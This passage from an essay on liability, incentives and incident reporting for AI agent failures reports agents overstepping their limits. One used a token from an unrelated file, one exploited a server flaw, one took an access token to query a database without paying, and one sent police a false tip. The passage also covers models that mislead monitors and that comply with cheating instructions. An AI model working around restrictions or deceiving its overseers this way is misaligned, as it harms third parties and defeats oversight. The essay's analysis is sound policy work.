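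Technology and business groups feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The California Legislature (2025) amended it that September to clarify that defendants can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or organizations. The plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case. Under the final text, the ticket company could not defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it could present evidence that the developer had concealed a known flaw.

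Part of the gap remains because a Californian defendant may still use evidence on foreseeability to argue, as Matthias did, that nobody could have predicted what the machine would do. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted". Its effect may depend on how specifically courts expect defendants to foresee a harm. If courts ask only whether a company could foresee that an agent with broad permissions might delete live data, few companies could now call such a deletion unforeseeable. Many still could if courts required them to foresee the particular chain of events.

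Another way to close the gap is by analogy with employees. Under vicarious liability, an employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful and had forbidden the act. The usual justifications are that the employer chooses the work, profits from it and can insure against losses, and these also apply to companies that use agents. Employers may escape liability when an employee goes off on a private errand, but this exception would rarely help companies that use agents, because an agent has no personal business and most of its harmful actions are attempts to finish a task someone gave it. The PocketOS agent, for example, used a token from an unrelated file to get past an obstacle in its assigned work.

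The analogy between AI agents and employees is imperfect. O'Keefe points out that vicarious liability depends on a wrongful act by the employee, and current law gives an AI agent no duty to breach. A court could instead ask whether the company was negligent in how it set up the agent, or treat the agent's conduct as if it were a person's. An employee also usually has one employer, while an agent may work for a deployer but be trained and instructed by a developer. Making the deployer pay first would be simplest for victims, who can usually identify it, but the developer would then need to bear some of the cost when the model was defective.

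Some proposals would instead make the AI system, or a company that it runs, liable. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Delaware officials unveiled a plan in July for a new legal structure that would give corporate personhood to firms run autonomously. That could help when an AI system causes harm and has no identifiable owner to hold accountable, a problem raised in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025). But such a firm would need enough capital or insurance to compensate its victims, and the people who set it up might use it to limit their own losses.

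Criminal law is harder to adapt, because serious offenses usually require proof of a person's intent, knowledge or recklessness. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by US senators for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. Civil liability could close the gap in compensation, but prosecutors bringing criminal charges against a company would normally still have to show what someone there knew or intended.

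### What an incident report should name

An incident report can name an agent's decision as a cause and also name the person or organization that must answer for it, without implying that anyone deserves punishment. The ticket company's report could state that the agent's decision to delete the database, despite receiving a list of 40 open connections, contributed to the loss. It could then state that the head of the platform team must answer for the agent's access, and the developer for the model's tendency to delete databases that are in use.

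Answering for an event here means explaining it, making sure the repair happens and, for an organization, compensating those harmed. People can do all of this for an event they did not choose, but punishing them is fair only if they had enough knowledge and control. Separating the duty to answer from punishment reduces Sparrow's dilemma for ordinary organizations, since they can always assign that duty, even when nobody is culpable. After a death, though, relatives may still want someone punished, and sometimes there will be nobody a court could punish fairly.

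A careless report could also turn the named person into a new moral crumple zone. Investigators should name a person only after checking that they had the authority, time and money to change the condition before the incident. By that standard, Vasquez would answer for her attention to the road, and Uber's managers for the disabled automatic braking and the weak supervision. If nobody at a company had authority over an agent's permissions, the report should say so and name the executive who could have given someone that authority.

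Organizations can largely settle who is accountable before an agent starts work. Some philosophers have proposed that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous military robot does. A company could adopt a milder version by naming an executive to be accountable for each agent with access to live systems. That executive should be able to refuse the deployment, because otherwise the company would only be choosing a scapegoat in advance.

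The finding about the agent's decision should rest on logs and reruns, because others may later rely on the agent's own account. In a Delaware lawsuit, for example, a plaintiff alleges that Google deliberately built bias against him into its AI model, and says the chatbot told him so. According to Claims Journal, the judge thought it premature to rule out that Google's AI could "review and understand its own programming". She was deciding only whether the case could go ahead. Still, if a company's report simply quotes its agent's confession, the other side in a lawsuit may rely on it too.

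Naming the developer in a report does not oblige it to reply. A deployer can use its contract to require the developer to preserve the model version, share the relevant records within a fixed time and name someone who will respond to incidents. Small customers may have too little bargaining power to get such terms. People harmed by an agent usually have no contract with its developer, so they would depend on a regulator or a court to get an explanation.

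## How blame rules affect the incentive to deploy agents and report failures

Rules about who is responsible for an agent's failures also affect how carefully people use the next agent. The managers who decide how much an agent may do alone benefit from the time it saves. If the company records the losses against someone else, those managers will accept more risk than the company should, which economists call moral hazard. The rules also affect whether people admit to a failure that nobody else has noticed.

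### A worked example

Suppose the ticket company also uses an agent to change its website, and an engineer can review each change for $20. Without review, one change in 1,000 causes a $100,000 loss, so the expected loss is $100 per change. Review lowers the rate to one in 10,000 and the expected loss to $10, so each $20 review lowers the expected loss by $90.

Now suppose the team that runs the agent pays for the reviews but bears only 10% of any loss. Each review costs the team $20 and saves it $9, so the team gains $11 per change by dropping the review. The table shows the expected result over 10,000 changes.

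| | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reviews | $200,000 | $0 |
| Losses | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Total cost to the company | $300,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Total cost to the team | $210,000 | $100,000 |

The team would keep the review if it bore more than about 22% of the losses ($20 divided by $90). Only losses charged to its budget count toward that share. If the company charged the team for every loss it traced but traced only one in five, the team would bear 20% on average and still drop the review.

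This can happen without anyone being reckless. A team that drops the review has about a 61% chance of seeing no loss in its next 500 changes, and may reasonably conclude that the reviews were a waste of time. Rasmussen described the same drift in organizations where people cannot see how close they are to the safety boundary.

The example assumes a good review, and real reviewers get tired. But a review at this price pays for itself if it prevents one loss in five, so the company should probably keep even a mediocre one.

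### Who bears the loss under each view

An investigator who takes the tool view can blame the wrong person for a loss. An engineer with a weekly target for using agents may want to check every change, but the manager who set the target decides how much time there is for checking. If the report blames "user error" and names only the engineer, the manager bears none of the loss and has no reason to change the target. The tool view works better for the company when the investigator traces the loss back to the people who chose the agent's access and settings, because they can change the risk.

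On the system-condition view, nobody may be charged for the loss. A thorough report might list ten contributing factors in six departments, and the company then pays for the loss from a central budget. A department that dropped a review therefore pays nothing. Google's practice of giving every repair an owner and a priority helps get repairs done, but it does less to discourage the next team from creating a similar weakness, unless managers also count the loss when they judge that team's work.

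Under the actor view, a deployer's managers can avoid the cost of an incident by treating "agent error" as outside their control or by making the developer pay. If the developer pays, it has a reason to retrain the model, which could protect thousands of other customers, but the ticket company has less reason to pay for reviews. And if the contract caps the developer's liability, most of the loss may stay in the ticket company's central budget, where no team is accountable for it.

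The deployer and the developer can both prevent the loss, but every dollar that one pays toward it reduces the other's share by a dollar. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) showed that when nobody can observe individual effort, no way of dividing a team's whole output among its members gives all of them enough reason to work hard.

A single company can avoid this problem because its internal charges don't have to add up to 100% of the loss. When the ticket company judges its teams' performance, it can count the full $100,000 against both the platform team and the team running the agent, since either could have saved the orders. This matches the degree-of-responsibility scores, in which several factors can each score 1. When two separate companies are involved, achieving the same effect usually takes a regulator or court, which could, for example, fine the developer and also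 make the deployer compensate its customers.

### The case against heavy blame

Charging people more for losses can also make them reject agents that would help the company. Suppose each change made by the agent saves $60 of engineers' time. After $20 for the review and $10 in expected losses, the company gains $30. A manager who gets credit for only a third of the saved time but is charged for all of the review and losses will lose $10 per change and refuse to use the agent. A real manager might refuse even with full credit, because a single $100,000 loss can end their career and they rarely get much recognition for many small savings.

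Not using the agent is also risky. If engineers working alone cause such a loss once in 2,000 changes, their expected loss is $50 per change, five times that of the agent with review. A company that investigates agent failures harshly but treats human ones as routine could push its managers to choose engineers working alone, the more dangerous option.

A company can also correct this incentive by sharing the cost of review, without assigning anyone more blame. In the first example, the team dropped the review because it paid the full cost of reviewing but only 10% of the losses. If the company paid 90% of the review cost from a central budget, the team would spend $2 to save $9 and would keep the review. In general, managers make the choice that is best for the company when they have the same share of the savings, the review costs and the losses.

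Heavy blame also discourages honest reports, which is why aviation protects people who file them. Suppose a team discovers a $100,000 loss that has a 20% chance of being found by someone else later. If the company charges the team 30% of any loss, reporting costs the team $30,000, while staying silent costs $6,000 on average. The company can make reporting cheaper than silence by charging more than $150,000 when it finds that the team hid the loss. The 30% charge for reported losses would still give the team a reason to continue the reviews, since each one would save it $27 and cost $20.

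Audits reduce the penalty needed. If they raised the chance of discovery to 50%, any charge above $60,000 for a hidden loss would make reporting cheaper than hiding. But a team can avoid a penalty for hiding losses by never looking for them, so a company that wants honest reports also has to require teams to look.

### Pressure to use agents

Several reports suggest that companies track the benefits of agents more carefully than the drawbacks. According to Gizmodo, Amazon told employees that it wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. A team can meet that target whether or not it reviews the code. David Loker, an executive at the code-review company CodeRabbit, told Nolan that it is "very easy to measure throughput increase" but hard to measure what the extra code causes later.

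The people who save time by using AI may not be the ones who repair its mistakes. Nolan cites a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly in which nearly 30% of senior engineers said fixing AI output used up most of the time they had saved, compared with 17% of junior developers. Seniors also shipped nearly 2.5 times as much AI-generated code as juniors did, so some of them were probably repairing their own work. But one London engineer described lower-paid staff producing poor code that a better-paid colleague then had to fix. A company that credits the lower-paid staff with the output and doesn't charge them for the repairs creates the incentive in the worked example.

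In a study of 470 proposed changes to open-source projects, CodeRabbit also reported that AI-written code had about 1.7 times as many issues as human-written code. CodeRabbit sells code review, so it gains from such findings, and coding models have improved greatly since that study in late 2025. Together, these findings show that teams often work under conditions that could lead them to drop reviews because someone else would bear the loss, but they don't show that any particular team did so.

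### Delegation and dishonesty

Delegating to a machine may also make it easier for people to do things they would be ashamed to do themselves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a standard measure of cheating. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by overstating their rolls.

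One group reported its own rolls. The others delegated the reports to a machine in one of three ways:

- Some wrote rules that specified what the machine should report for each roll.
- Some chose a set of example reports, honest or dishonest, to train the machine.
- Some set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. Among participants who delegated, the share fell to about 75% with rules, 50% with training examples and 15% with the dial. A second experiment, in which participants could choose whether to delegate, produced very similar results. Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they don't have to spell out the dishonest act, as when they turn a dial toward profit instead of writing "report a six when the roll is a two".

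The 15% figure probably overstates the effect. The dial had five settings between its two ends, and the researchers counted participants as honest only if they chose full accuracy, so even one notch toward profit counted as partial cheating. The main findings still held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead.

In a later experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, as people do with today's agents. They were not significantly more likely to ask a machine to cheat than to ask a human assistant. About half of the human assistants refused instructions to cheat fully, even though the researchers paid them to comply, while the AI models overwhelmingly complied. The best safeguard was a strongly worded ban on the specific kind of cheating, added to the user's instructions. It usually did not eliminate the problem, and someone has to write a new ban for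 each task.

These experiments used older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and stakes of a few cents. They measured deliberate lying for gain, which is different from skipping a review. Still, they suggest what investigators should look for. A manager who tells an agent to "clear the backlog by Friday" has not told it to bypass a check, and can sincerely deny having wanted that. If investigators accept that denial whenever the agent chose how to do the task, managers have a reason to keep their instructions vague. So investigators should ask what a reasonable person would have expected the agent to do with such an instruction, and whether the manager benefited from not knowing.

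### Insurance

Insurance changes who bears a loss, so it can weaken or restore the incentive to take care. If the ticket company pays a flat fee for coverage, it has little reason to pay for reviews. If the insurer instead charges $100 per change without review and $10 with it, the company gets the full $90 saving. A deductible can also make reviews worthwhile. If the company pays the first $25,000 of each $100,000 loss, a $20 review saves it $22.50 on average, so the review is just worth buying.

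The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims involving any use of AI, including in products that a customer sells. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the US insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

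Other firms began to sell insurance specifically for AI. In 2025, the Toronto company Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London introduced policies for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. AIUC, a startup launched the same year, links its insurance for agents to audits against its own safety standard.

An insurance exclusion makes a deployer bear its own losses, which encourages care as long as the deployer can pay. PocketOS is a small business with many customers who depended on its data. A firm like that could go bankrupt before compensating everyone, so it would bear only part of a very large loss. Specialized policies could encourage more care if the premium depended on permissions, backups and reviews. But insurers need to know how often agents cause losses, which requires deployers and developers to find and report their failures.

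### What self-discovery misses

Even an honest company can report only the failures it notices. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes several cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites.

In one incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders and used the tip form to claim it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene. The page contained no description of the perpetrator. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form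 submissions".

The model sent the tip on July 18. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it on September 28 and told the police on October 7, although Anthropic says it told them on October 8. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72 of the 81 days, so a rule requiring companies to report promptly after discovery would have affected only the last nine.

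The police could not have filled that gap. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, and then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. The model had left the name and contact fields empty, so the tip looked like any other anonymous message. When an agent's action looks like ordinary human activity, often only the company with the transcripts can discover it.

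That company also decides what to search for. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic began its review in July with cybersecurity tests, then looked for other incidents as severe as the break-ins, and then for milder cases. Looking for the worst cases first is sensible, but it delays the search for milder ones.

The search tools also matter. The July scan that missed the fourth break-in relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In the larger scan that followed, a first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, too many for any human team to read, and Claude reviewed them. But Anthropic had already found that a Claude model's reasoning could mislead a monitor into overlooking an attack, so a reviewer from the same model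 family may miss the same things.

The October cases involved more than web forms. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a tool it needed on a university's server, so it found and exploited a flaw in a script there to run commands. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database behind it "without paying the fee". Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. It considers them much less severe than the break-ins and says they had minimal impact.

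Outsiders cannot judge how common such behavior is because, as Rijo points out, Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. A deployer would need those figures to decide how much review to pay for, and an insurer would need them to set a premium. Anthropic also said that its new blocking tools stopped every case it described. The tools needed to pass that test, but it was an easy one because the engineers already knew the cases. It is more persuasive that Anthropic turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring works.

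The case also fits the incentive model. Anthropic got more realistic evaluations by testing on live websites, while the people who ran those sites bore the risk. The police had not agreed to take part and gained nothing from the test.

Anthropic published these cases voluntarily and drew critical headlines for it. According to a summary by Bot Mutiny, Google's Gemini model entered three real companies' websites during a test in May, and Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it. Google says the model stopped each time. If the companies that search hardest for such incidents attract the most criticism, others have a reason to search less. Conrad Stosz, of the AI oversight lab Transluce, called Anthropic's disclosure encouraging but said it "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification".

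### Who must report

Three sets of rules require or commit AI companies to report serious incidents. They differ in whom they cover and what counts as serious.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | Usually 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 for a death, and 2 for critical infrastructure |
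| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most capable models who have signed the code | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, which take very large amounts of computing power to train | Mainly incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

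Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers report to national market surveillance authorities, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists the first aim of reporting as early warning of harmful patterns and the second as accountability for providers. These aims can conflict, which is why aviation keeps safety reports separate from blame.

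The European Commission originally told companies to expect the reporting rules from August 2026. An amending regulation moved the deadline for most high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so the reporting duty will probably have little practical effect on most of them before then. The Commission appears not to have published a final version of its guidance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the whole Act will be in effect.

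Most coding agents would fall outside Article 73 even then, because the high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. Mills notes that a deployer who adapts a general agent for one of those uses takes on the provider's duties. That puts the duties on the company that chose the high-risk use, although a small deployer may not know it has become a provider.

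The way investigators assign causation can determine whether anyone has to report a failure. Under Article 73, a provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A provider that uses "cause" as narrowly as Amazon did after its retail outage might conclude that it need not report. The Act limits this by covering harm that a system "directly or indirectly" leads to, but the provider still makes the first judgment and has an interest in finding no link.

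Article 73 also bars a provider investigating an incident from altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. For an AI agent, that should mean keeping the model version and settings that investigators would need to rerun it.

The European Commission published the EU's voluntary code of practice in July 2025. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office gained powers to enforce those duties in August 2026. Signatories promise a root-cause analysis that describes the model's outputs, the inputs and other factors that contributed to them, and any safeguards that failed. This is close to the actor view. Such an analysis would produce much of the evidence that the ticket company lacks, but a developer could satisfy the wording without examining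 its own deadlines or management. An analysis of Mythos 5 that covered only what the code requires might never have reached the choice between two versions of the model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has a higher threshold. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model's escape from its developer's control must be reported only if it causes death or injury. One provision covers near misses by requiring reports when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

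The false police tip would probably not have triggered any of these rules, and the loss of PocketOS's database probably would have done so only if it counted as serious harm to property and involved a high-risk system. This is a weakness because small incidents occur more often than disasters and can reveal the same faults. EU aviation law requires staff to report hazards before anyone gets hurt, but nothing equivalent exists for agents. All three deadlines also start when the company learns of the incident, so a company that does less to detect incidents has fewer deadlines to meet.

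### An independent investigator

Several researchers have proposed a public body that would investigate AI failures the way aviation boards investigate crashes. In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman suggested a National Algorithms Safety Board, modeled on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

The NTSB can demand evidence but cannot fine anyone or change a regulation. Manufacturers and airlines contribute technical experts to its inquiries, but lawyers and insurers may not take part on their behalf. US courts cannot admit the board's report in a lawsuit for damages. These rules make candor less risky for companies without shielding them from liability, because victims can still sue using other evidence. A similar body for AI could ask a developer why it released a particular model, and courts could not use the body's conclusions to decide who pays damages.

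The United States has tried this approach for computer security. The government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, and the board later examined how hackers had broken into Microsoft's email service in 2023. Microsoft had published a likely explanation of how the hackers obtained a crucial digital key, then realized it had no evidence for that explanation. It issued a correction in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. A company can therefore leave an explanation uncorrected for months after its engineers stop believing it, if nobody outside has the authority to ask about it.

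Such bodies can also be fragile. That board had no power to compel evidence, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. METR's inquiry into the Claude break-ins likewise depends on an agreement with the company under investigation.

An investigator of AI agents would need some powers that an aviation board does not. A crash is hard to hide, but nobody outside Anthropic could have found the police tip, so the investigator should be able to search a sample of transcripts in addition to responding to reports. The developer would also need to keep old model versions and provide the computing power to rerun them. Transcripts can contain customers' secrets, which would limit how much the investigator could publish.

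It could not investigate every deleted database either. The best candidates would be failures that recur with the same model at different companies, because each deployer sees only its own incident and the developer has the most to lose by connecting them. The ticket company might regard its deletion as bad luck, but an investigator with twenty similar reports could ask the developer why its model keeps deleting databases that are in use, and could warn the other customers before they lose theirs.
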